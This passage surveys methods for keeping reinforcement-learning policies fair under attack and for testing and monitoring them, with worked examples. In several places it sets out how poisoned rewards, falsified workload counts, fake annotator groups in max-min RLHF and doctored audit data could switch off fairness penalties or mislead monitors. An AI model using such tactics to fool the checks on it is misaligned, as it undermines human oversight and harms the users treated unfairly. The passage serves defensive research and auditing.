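The learners also have no states. They treat each creator's reward function and the mix of viewers as fixed, so they cannot represent a creator who leaves after a bad month or an audience that shrinks as a result. Extending the defence to a Markov decision process would add its longer exploration to a problem where exact fairness can already take exponentially long to learn, as Jabbari and colleagues proved.

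## Training deep policies to stay fair under attack

The bandit defence relies on the fact that false rewards of a known total size can shift an average by only a limited amount. Many of the schedulers and traffic signals that researchers have attacked use deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the actions. Such a network seldom has a comparable limit, so designers try to build protection into its training.

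One line of research trains policies to be fair, and another trains them to withstand attacks. A policy that stays fair under attack would need both kinds of training.

### Penalties for unequal returns

The simplest approach subtracts a penalty for unfairness from whatever the agent already maximises. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, did this for PPO, the algorithm also used to train chatbots. Their method, Fair-PPO, maximises

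$$L_{\text{PPO}} - \lambda\left(\alpha\,\big|\bar G_1 - \bar G_0\big| + \beta\,\big|\bar V_1 - \bar V_0\big|\right)$$

where $\bar G_1$ and $\bar G_0$ are the average returns of two groups in the last episode, and $\bar V_1$ and $\bar V_0$ are the returns the network predicts for them from now on. The designer sets the weights $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

One test used a simulated hospital where 300 patients arrive each day, some with impaired mobility. Three agents send patients to wards, assign escorts and move doctors between wards. The table compares ordinary PPO, Fair-PPO and SOTO, an earlier method that maximises a welfare function.

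| Training method | Patients treated per day | Reward gap between impaired and other patients |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 105.9 | 6.83 |
| Fair-PPO, $\alpha = 0.25$, $\beta = 0.25$ | 105.7 | 6.98 |
| Fair-PPO, $\alpha = 0.25$, $\beta = 0.5$ | 105.8 | 6.62 |
| Fair-PPO, $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.25$ | 68.7 | 5.31 |
| SOTO | 240.0 | 9.10 |

The fairest setting narrowed the gap by 22% but treated 35% fewer patients, and one setting left the gap slightly wider than PPO. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because ordinary PPO treated only 64 patients a day in another of the paper's comparisons. SOTO treated more than twice as many patients as PPO, but its gap was a third larger. Impaired patients could well prefer SOTO's hospital, but we can't tell from the gap alone.

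A fixed penalty also gives the designer no control over how fair the result will be. Ekpo, Liur and colleagues (2025), in *AdaFair-MARL*, let the designer choose a minimum value $\tau$ for Jain's index $F$ and adjust the penalty during training. In simplified form, the agents receive $r - \lambda(\tau - F)$ as their reward, and after each update

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\,(\tau - F)$$

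with $\lambda$ kept between 0 and a cap of 20. The penalty weight rises while the index is too low and falls once the index exceeds the target.

They tested this on three simulated medical workers who share the steps of resuscitating a patient. Without a fairness term, the index for workload averaged 0.33, roughly what it would be if one worker did everything. With targets of 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85, it averaged 0.60, 0.64, 0.67 and 0.93. The team completed the task in 86–93% of episodes with the fairness term and 83% without it, so the term did not visibly reduce task completion.

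Ekpo and colleagues report that 99–100% of test episodes met the target, which does not fit these averages. If 99% of episodes had scored at least 0.75, the average could not have been 0.67. At the strictest target, $\lambda$ ended at its cap in every run, which suggests that the constraint was still hard to meet at the end of training.

### Maximising a welfare function

A welfare function can replace the total as the training objective. With the generalised Gini function, each update follows

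$$\nabla W = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\, \nabla J_{(k)}$$

where $J_{(k)}$ is the return of the entity that currently ranks $k$-th from the bottom. The update therefore favours changes that help the worst-off entity. SOTO gives each agent one set of outputs that pursues its own reward and another that pursues welfare.

Training does not always achieve what the objective rewards. In *Beyond Scalar Welfare* (2026), Nguyen, Pham and colleagues tested SOTO on four agents sharing one server. The server was busy 98–99% of the time, but the worst-off agent got almost no use of it.

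Their own method uses an adjustable penalty like AdaFair-MARL's but measures inequity differently. It ignores any agent whose outcome is within a tolerance band around the average, and measures how unevenly the remaining deviations are distributed. Adding the method to FEN, another fair learner, cut this measure from 10.90 to 7.43 while keeping the server equally busy. Adding it to SOTO also lowered the measure, but the worst-off agent still got almost nothing.

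The measure has a serious flaw, which is that it can be zero for an unequal distribution, just as it is for complete equality. If two agents receive 20 each and two receive nothing, all four are 10 away from the average, and the measure is zero because these deviations are the same size.

### How false data could misdirect the correction

Fair training relies on recorded outcomes, which an attacker may be able to change. Suppose groups A and B both have a true average return of 10, and an attacker adds 4 to every recorded return in group B. Fair-PPO's penalty then measures a gap of 4 in B's favour. If the policy can move returns freely between the groups, training will shift 2 from B to A to equalise the recorded averages. This creates a true gap of 4, with average returns of 12 for A and 8 for B.

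An attacker could also switch off an adaptive penalty by falsifying workload counts. With a target of 0.75 and $\eta = 0.01$, false counts that raise the apparent index to 0.95 lower the penalty weight $\lambda$ by 0.002 per update, so a weight of 5 would reach zero after 2,500 updates. Neither La Malfa and colleagues nor Ekpo and colleagues tested such an attack.

Some methods have stronger theoretical guarantees but assume there is no adversary. In *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (2023), Yin, Raab and colleagues studied decisions, such as lending, to which the population responds over time. Over $K$ episodes, their algorithm keeps both regret and excess unfairness to the order of $\sqrt{K}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the rules governing the population's response stay the same, but an attacker who changes tactics can break this assumption.

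In *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics*, Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues (2024) adjust the rewards and observations that the learning algorithm receives, but not the algorithm itself, so that different groups appear to behave alike. A bank might override some applicants' credit scores, for example. An attacker who gained control of these adjustments could use them to steer the policy. The method also requires data on each person's group.

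### Learning against an attacker

Adversarial training for reinforcement learning alternates between searching for an attack that lowers the current policy's return and updating the policy on episodes played under that attack. The attack's strength is hard to choose because the agent learns little from a weak attack, while a strong one can make the task impossible, leaving no reward to learn from.

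Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with an agent that must cross a narrow bridge. In open terrain the agent can recover from badly distorted observations, but on the bridge the same distortion would make crossing virtually impossible. They therefore vary the strength from state to state. An attack $\xi$ is allowed only if

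$$Q^{\xi}(s,a) \ge Q^{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\left(Q^{\text{clean}}(s,a) - Q^{\text{worst}}(s,a)\right)$$

where each term is the best return achievable from that point: under the attack, under the worst attack, and under none. If the clean value is 10, the worst is 2 and $\alpha = 0.6$, the attack must leave a return of at least 6.8 within reach.

These values are unknown in practice, so a second network predicts the return for each attack strength, using a copy of the agent that lags behind the current one. At every step, the method tries 40 strengths and finds the largest that leaves enough return. It then draws the actual strength at random, usually below that limit.

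In tests on HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, agents trained against attacks of one fixed strength performed well only against attacks of similar strength. Training with random strengths protected agents against a wider range. The reward-preserving method with $\alpha = 0.6$ achieved a higher return than either approach, both across the range of attacks and with no attack. Schott and colleagues used three training runs on one task, tested only observation attacks, and measured only total return.

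Another defence makes the policy harder to predict. In *Robust Network Slicing*, Wang, Gursoy and Velipasalar (2023) trained five policies for a simulated network and switched between them at random. They treated the contest with a jammer as a game and calculated the probability of using each policy from its past results. During training, each policy lost reward for making the same choices as the others, which kept the five from converging.

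The network has five base stations, 30 users and 16 channels, and the jammer can block eight channels at a time. The table shows the share of requests the network completed.

| Jammer | One policy | Five policies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 95.2% |
| One jamming policy, same power as a base station | 73.7% | 84.9% |
| Several jamming policies, same power | 72.6% | 78.8% |
| One jamming policy, a million times the power | 58.8% | 76.5% |
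| Several jamming policies, a million times the power | 55.4% | 76.8% |

The ensemble helped against every jammer and did not reduce the number of completed requests when there was no jamming. Its objective is the sum of rewards over all base stations, but jamming affects some stations more than others. In an earlier test with a single policy, the station nearest the jammer completed 67% of its requests, compared with 74% for the whole network. Wang and colleagues give no figures by station for the ensemble, so it may have helped distant users more than those near the jammer.

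### The joint objective

A designer who wants fairness to survive an attack could train the policy to solve

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\xi \in \mathcal{B}} \; W\big(J_1(\pi,\xi), \dots, J_n(\pi,\xi)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of attacks the designer allows for, $J_i$ is the return of entity $i$ under attack, and $W$ is a welfare function. If $W$ is the sum, this is ordinary robust training. If $W$ is the lowest return, training prefers the policy that leaves three creators with (6, 6, 6) to the one that leaves them with (10, 10, 1).

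The adversary also chooses differently when it minimises the lowest return instead of the total. It then picks the earlier attack that leaves (14, 14, 0) over the one that leaves (7, 7, 7). With Gini weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, both attacks score 7, so even a welfare function can fail to distinguish an attack that leaves someone with nothing from one that doesn't.

Welfare is hard to maximise because it does not add up over time, and standard algorithms rely on splitting a return into the reward now and the value of what follows. Suppose welfare is the lower of two creators' rewards. Creator A received 10 units yesterday and B none, and today's 10 units can go to either. Today's welfare is zero whichever creator gets them, so an agent that adds up daily welfare has no reason to choose B. Over both days, however, welfare is 10 if B gets them and zero if A does. The agent therefore needs a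 record of what each entity has already received.

For the attacker's side, a piece of algebra removes this difficulty. Generalised Gini welfare equals the smallest weighted sum that any ordering of the weights can produce:

$$W(J) = \min_{\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{\sigma(i)}\, J_i$$

A weighted sum of returns does add up over time, so a designer could run an existing attack against a fixed policy once for each ordering of the entities and keep the most damaging result. The number of orderings grows from six for three entities to about 3.6 million for ten. Max-min fairness needs only one attack per entity, but that is still 1,000 attacks for every policy update on a platform with 1,000 creators.

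Different entities may also face different attacks. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, defines a model that suits this case, in which the adversary falsifies what some of the agents observe and has a separate set of possible false observations for each. A phone near a jammer and a phone far away could then have different limits on how much the adversary can falsify their observations.

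Training may never settle, because the adversary also adapts to the policy. Suppose a policy can guard only one of two users, a guarded user receives 10, and an attacked user without a guard receives nothing. If the policy guards A, the adversary attacks B. When the policy switches to B, the adversary returns to A, so the worst-off user always receives nothing. A policy that randomly guards each user half the time gives both an expected return of at least 5. Random switching between policies, as in the network ensemble, could therefore improve fairness as well as total performance.

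Reward-preserving attacks would also need a change, because their condition applies only to the total return. If three entities receive 10 each without an attack, the worst attack leaves them nothing, and $\alpha = 0.6$, an allowed attack must leave a total return of 18 achievable. An attack that limits the entities to (9, 9, 0) meets this condition, but no policy can then help the third entity, so the agent cannot learn to protect it. Applying the condition to each entity's return separately would avoid this problem.

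### Protecting the worst-served group

Two existing methods come close to the joint objective. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Group Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Latent Variables*, consider an agent that is not told which group of tasks it faces. The agent keeps a probability for each group, updates these probabilities as it acts, and plans for the worst probabilities within a set distance of its estimate.

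Suppose a policy earns 10 on one group of tasks and 2 on another, and the agent considers them equally likely. If the probabilities may be wrong by up to 0.2, the worst case is a 30% chance of the first group and a 70% chance of the second, which gives an expected return of 4.4. A policy chosen this way is less cautious than one chosen only for its return on the worst group, which here is 2. It can still do badly on that group if the agent believes the group is unlikely.

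Xu and colleagues mention deliberate tampering as one reason the probabilities may be wrong. They tested the method on a lunar lander, HalfCheetah and simulated football, where the groups were conditions such as a failed joint or a type of football player. The method generally withstood errors in the probabilities better than the alternatives. For HalfCheetah, allowing for errors of up to 0.2 improved robustness, but training easily became unstable at 0.25 or above.

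Max-min RLHF applies a similar idea to human feedback. It sorts annotators into groups with similar preferences, fits a reward model $r_g$ to each group, and trains the chatbot to maximise the lowest group's average score:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_g \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r_g(x,y)\right]$$

This prevents a majority from outvoting a minority, but it gives a fake minority great influence. Suppose real annotators score full answers 1 and refusals 0, while fake accounts that supply 1% of the comparisons do the reverse. In ordinary RLHF, full answers win 99% of comparisons and refusals become rare. If max-min RLHF treats the fake accounts as a group, the best policy refuses half the time, because any other rate would leave one group scoring below 0.5. The size of the fake group makes no difference once the method has recognised it. Removing the false comparisons first would solve this, but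 the remedies that Hahm and colleagues tried on another kind of skewed feedback either failed or limited gains in quality.

### What each method leaves open

The entries on open attack routes follow from what each method relies on, since most of the studies did not test them.

| Method | What it protects | Attack route left open | Cost | Needs group membership? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-PPO | Equal average returns for two groups | False rewards, group labels or observations | Up to 35% fewer patients treated | Yes |
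| AdaFair-MARL | An even workload | False workload counts or observations | No loss of task success in one test | No |
| Welfare objectives | Worse-off entities, if training succeeds | False rewards or observations | Can lower the total | No, but needs each entity's return |
| Reward-preserving attacks | Total return when observations are false | Poisoned rewards; harm moved between entities | Extra networks to train | No |
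| Policy ensemble | Total requests completed under jamming | False reports; harm concentrated on a few users | Five policies to train | No |
| Group distributionally robust training | Return when the agent misjudges its task group | Poisoned rewards; errors beyond the set limit | Slightly lower return in football than with exact knowledge of the group | Needs the possible groups, but infers which applies |
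| Max-min RLHF | The worst-served group of annotators | Fake groups | Can lower the average score | No, if it infers the groups |

Combining methods from this table is an obvious next step, since fairness training and adversarial training worked best together in Chai and Wang's classifiers. That result may not carry over to policies.

In 2024, Reuel and Ma called policies that are both fair and robust a critical need. One query on the preprint server arXiv, with six results from 2023 onwards, found no deep reinforcement learning method tested for both fairness and resistance to attack, though this search is too small to show that no such method exists. The closest match was a defence that Zhang and Wang tested for both, but only on bandits.

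## Testing and monitoring for unequal treatment

Training does not yet guarantee that a policy will stay fair under attack, so developers also need ways to detect unfairness. They can test a policy before it goes into use, when they can restart a simulator as often as they like, and monitor it during use, when each decision affects someone.

### Searching for unfair episodes

A team of agents can earn a high total return while one member gets almost nothing. *FairTest* (Wang and Xie, 2026) looks for such cases with a genetic search, which keeps the most promising candidates, combines and alters them, and repeats. Each candidate is an episode, one complete run of the trained policy. An episode fails if Jain's index for the agents' rewards is at or below a threshold of 0.67 or 0.80, depending on the task.

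Three scores guide the search: the measured index of an episode, the probability that the episode is fair (as predicted by a model trained on earlier episodes), and the policy's uncertainty. Uncertainty matters because a small disturbance can change an agent's choice when two actions look almost equally good. The search creates new candidates by joining the start of one episode to the end of another, or by returning the simulator to an earlier moment, changing the agents' positions and speeds, and letting the policy continue.

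Wang and Xie tested three-agent teams on covering landmarks, collecting food and chasing prey. They trained the teams with IQL, in which each agent learns separately, and QMIX, which trains the agents together. The table gives the average number of failures over ten runs, each with a stated budget of 18,000 episodes. Of the rival methods, GMT generates unusual starting states, MASTest looks for diverse team behaviour, and STARLA is a genetic search designed for single agents.

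| Task and training | Random | GMT | MASTest | STARLA | FairTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks, IQL | 84 | 546 | 1 | 39 | 1,127 |
| Landmarks, QMIX | 96 | 736 | 35 | 44 | 1,055 |
| Food, IQL | 4,702 | 6,576 | 4,323 | 2,304 | 20,592 |
| Food, QMIX | 4,707 | 6,369 | 4,040 | 1,555 | 19,403 |
| Prey, IQL | 883 | 499 | 50 | 202 | 4,523 |
| Prey, QMIX | 433 | 273 | 47 | 238 | 1,931 |

FairTest found the most failures in every row, on average 221% more than the strongest rival. But in the food task it found more failures than the 18,000 episodes in its budget. The budget appears to count only the episodes the search keeps, because three rounds, each with 1,500 starting episodes and three generations of 1,500, make exactly 18,000. Each round also picks its starting episodes from 7,500 random candidates, and running these adds 22,500 episodes. If GMT had run all 40,500 episodes and kept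 finding failures at the same rate, it would have found about 1,230 and 1,660 in the landmarks task, more than FairTest, but FairTest would still have led in the other two tasks.

Most of FairTest's advantage came from filtering candidates by predicted fairness and uncertainty before continuing the search. In the prey task with IQL, the search found 4,523 failures with the filter and 1,046 without it. An unguided search found 908, so the three scores added little without the filter.

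In the random tests, policies trained for team return produced uneven episodes about 26% of the time in the food task, 2–5% in the prey task and 0.5% in the landmarks task. These failures do not establish that a policy consistently disadvantages the same agent, because an agent that loses out in one episode may do best in the next. Some failures are also minor. In the prey task, an agent's reward is minus its distance from the prey, summed over the episode. Totals of −1, −1 and −3 give an index of 0.76, which fails, while −100, −100 and −150 give 0.96, which passes although every agent did far worse.

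Wang and Xie's search finds unlucky executions without involving an adversary. It changes the agents' true positions, whereas an attacker might falsify what the agents observe or poison their training. A tester could instead alter the agents' observations within the limits an attacker would face, but Wang and Xie did not try this.

### What a monitor estimates

A runtime monitor updates its estimate of a system's unfairness, and the margin of error, after each decision. In 2023, *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* extended monitors to systems whose internal states are partly hidden, and *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* extended them to fairness that changes over time. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) brought together monitors for systems whose rules stay fixed and tested them on lending and college admissions.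 Each update took less than a millisecond, so computing time is not the main obstacle.

A monitor can count past decisions exactly, but it needs statistics to estimate the probabilities behind them. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, give the margin of error when the probability of choosing creator A over creator B is fixed. After $t$ decisions, with confidence $1-\delta$, it is

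$$\varepsilon_t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t}}$$

A margin of 0.1 at 95% confidence requires 185 decisions if the monitor checks only once, at a time chosen in advance. A monitor that checks after every decision has more chances to be wrong, so it needs about 880 decisions, according to the formula for continuous checking.

The probability may also change. Suppose a platform favours A 90% of the time for a long stretch, then B 90% of the time for another, and keeps alternating. The long-run split is even, but a monitor that assumes a fixed probability would report bias with high confidence during the first stretch. To handle such patterns, the monitor needs an upper limit on the system's mixing time, which is roughly how long the starting state keeps affecting the system's behaviour. With a mixing time of 10 decisions, the formula requires about 16,600 decisions for the same margin of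 0.1. This figure still assumes that the underlying rules stay the same.

Long averages can hide recent harm. If a platform splits 10,000 showings evenly between A and B and then gives the next 200 to A, B's overall share is still 49%. *Monitoring Discounted Sum Properties* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) studies averages that give less weight to decisions further from the moment of interest. If each past decision counts 1% less than the one after it, B's share falls to about 7%. However, the margin of error never shrinks below about 0.1, however long the monitor runs, because old data have almost no weight. Reducing the weight by only 0.1% per decision lowers that limit to 0.03 but makes the monitor slower to react.

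### How many decisions an auditor needs

Suppose an auditor wants to tell whether a platform splits its showings 60/40 between two creators instead of 50/50. The auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants a 90% chance of detecting the uneven split. The number of decisions needed is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 1.28\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 260$$

Reliably detecting a 60/40 split takes more than 185 decisions, because a sample of that size has a margin of error of 0.1 and would rule out an even split only about half the time. Detecting a 55/45 split takes about 1,050 decisions, and detecting a 51/49 split takes about 26,000.

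The auditor needs 260 decisions for every context, because a platform could favour A among sports fans and B among music fans while splitting its showings evenly overall. Zhang and Wang warn that aggregate measures can conceal violations in rare contexts. With 1,000 equally common kinds of viewer, the auditor needs 260,000 decisions. If one kind makes up one viewer in 100,000, collecting 260 decisions about it takes 26 million viewers.

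Testing 1,000 contexts at the 5% level would also produce about 50 false alarms on a fair platform. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the auditor can use a level of 0.005% for each context, which requires more data. The table gives the number of decisions needed per context.

| Task | One context | Each of 1,000 contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a 60/40 split, one check | 260 | 705 |
| Estimate the split to within 0.1, one check | 185 | 530 |
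| Estimate the split to within 0.1, continuous checking | 880 | 1,660 |

Complete exclusion is much easier to detect. If A gets 16 showings in a row, the auditor can reject an equal split, even after correcting for testing 1,000 contexts. The platform's staff may not need to count showings, since they can read the probabilities from the policy. The covert bandit attack, which leaves the order of regret unchanged, removes a creator completely from part of the audience, so the hard part of detecting it is knowing that the creator deserved an equal share.

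### Monitoring deployed systems

*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that raises an alarm when a chosen measure of unfairness passes a limit. When data are scarce, the tool can pull an estimate toward a prior assumption, which should reduce false alarms but may delay real ones in rare contexts. The paper applies it to the Google Play Store's moderation decisions for December 2025, taken from a European Union database. Automated systems consistently made more than 90% of the decisions about Italian and English content. For German content, the share often fell below 80% but approached 100% at weekends. A shortage of German-speaking moderators might explain this, but the tool cannot identify the cause.

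*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) describes earlier audits which found that Meta's delivery of housing and job ads discriminated by race and gender, even when advertisers had targeted a balanced audience. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta must bring the audience of each housing ad closer to the mix of people eligible to see it. Among ads shown at least 1,000 times, 91.7% must have a gender mix within 10 percentage points of the eligible audience's.

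*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains that an outside reviewer checks compliance by recalculating the gaps from totals that Meta supplies. The reviewer has little way to verify those totals and receives none for ads shown fewer than 300 times. The measure also counts the times an ad is shown rather than the people who see it, so Meta could improve its results by showing an ad repeatedly to the same users.

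Imana and colleagues ran their own test by buying pairs of identical ads, one with Meta's correction and one without. The correction narrowed the gaps but raised the cost of reaching each person, so a fixed budget reached fewer people. The reviewer could not have learned this from the compliance figures, because it receives no information about costs.

### When the evidence of merit is false

An even split of exposure is fair only if the two creators are equally good. A monitor of merit-based fairness therefore has to estimate merit as well as exposure, and the obvious data to use for merit is the platform's record of rewards. If an attacker has lowered B's recorded average from 0.6 to 0.45, the monitor will classify the platform's preference for A as fair.

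More data of the same kind may not help. Once the platform has dropped B, it records no new rewards for B. If B stays on the platform and the tampering continues, the monitor's margin of error will shrink around the wrong value. A monitor that measures only how evenly showings are divided avoids this problem, but it also raises an alarm whenever a creator gets more showings because they really are better.

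The monitor thus needs evidence of merit that the attacker cannot change. One option is to verify a sample of rewards, for example through a secure channel or an audit. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studies a bandit that can request the true reward of its latest choice. With no cap on verifications, the bandit can restore the normal order of regret using an average number proportional to $\log T$, no matter how much the attacker changes the other rewards. If the number is capped and the cap grows more slowly than $T$, the bandit cannot fully recover from an attacker with an unlimited budget.

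These results concern regret, not the number of verified rewards needed to check fairness. By the formula for a single check, estimating B's average to within 0.05 at 95% confidence takes about 740 verified showings, if rewards lie between 0 and 1. This would expose the false drop of 0.15, but the auditor would need about 740 more showings for each additional creator and each kind of viewer. Even then, the auditor could establish only that two creators' averages are nearly equal, because no finite sample can rule out a tiny difference.

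Excluded creators have no new showings to verify, so the platform also needs to randomise some exposure. In the earlier two-creator example, B needed another 125 untampered showings before the gap fell within the threshold. If the platform assigned 1% of viewers to A or B at random, B would get those showings after about 25,000 viewers, and the platform could then reinstate it. Collecting 740 showings would take about 148,000 viewers. Ordinary exploration may be far too slow for this. Rangi and colleagues prove that UCB tries every arm at least $\ln(t/2)$ times in $t$ rounds, but that guarantees only 13 showings in a million rounds.

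Randomised exposure without verification can fail if the attack continues. The attacker needs to corrupt only the few random showings of B, and the total change needed to keep B below the threshold grows only with the square root of the number of those showings. Verifying them would remove this advantage.

A platform can also judge merit from something other than viewers' behaviour, such as expert ratings or contractual entitlements. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) considers two advertisers whose fair shares depend on their bids, so false clicks cannot change these targets. A "shield" tracks the share each advertiser has received and sometimes reverses a decision that favours the one above its target. Reversals become more likely as the share moves further from the target.

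For example, when bids are equal, the shield could reverse such a decision with probability $3(x-0.5)^2$, where $x$ is A's share so far. The probability is 3% when A's share is 60% and 27% when it is 80%. If the platform would otherwise choose A 80% of the time, this shield lowers A's long-run share to about 70%. A steeper function would bring it closer to 50% but reverse more decisions. Cano and colleagues prove short-term and long-term guarantees for a fixed, known decision probability. The guarantees are weaker if the probability changes, as it could under an attack.

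Attackers may also target the audit. *Perturbation Effects on Accuracy and Fairness among Similar Individuals* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found that replacing a small part of a classifier's test data with specially altered cases could make the classifier look fairer or less fair than it was. An auditor can make this harder by choosing cases at random and keeping the selection secret until the platform has recorded its decisions.
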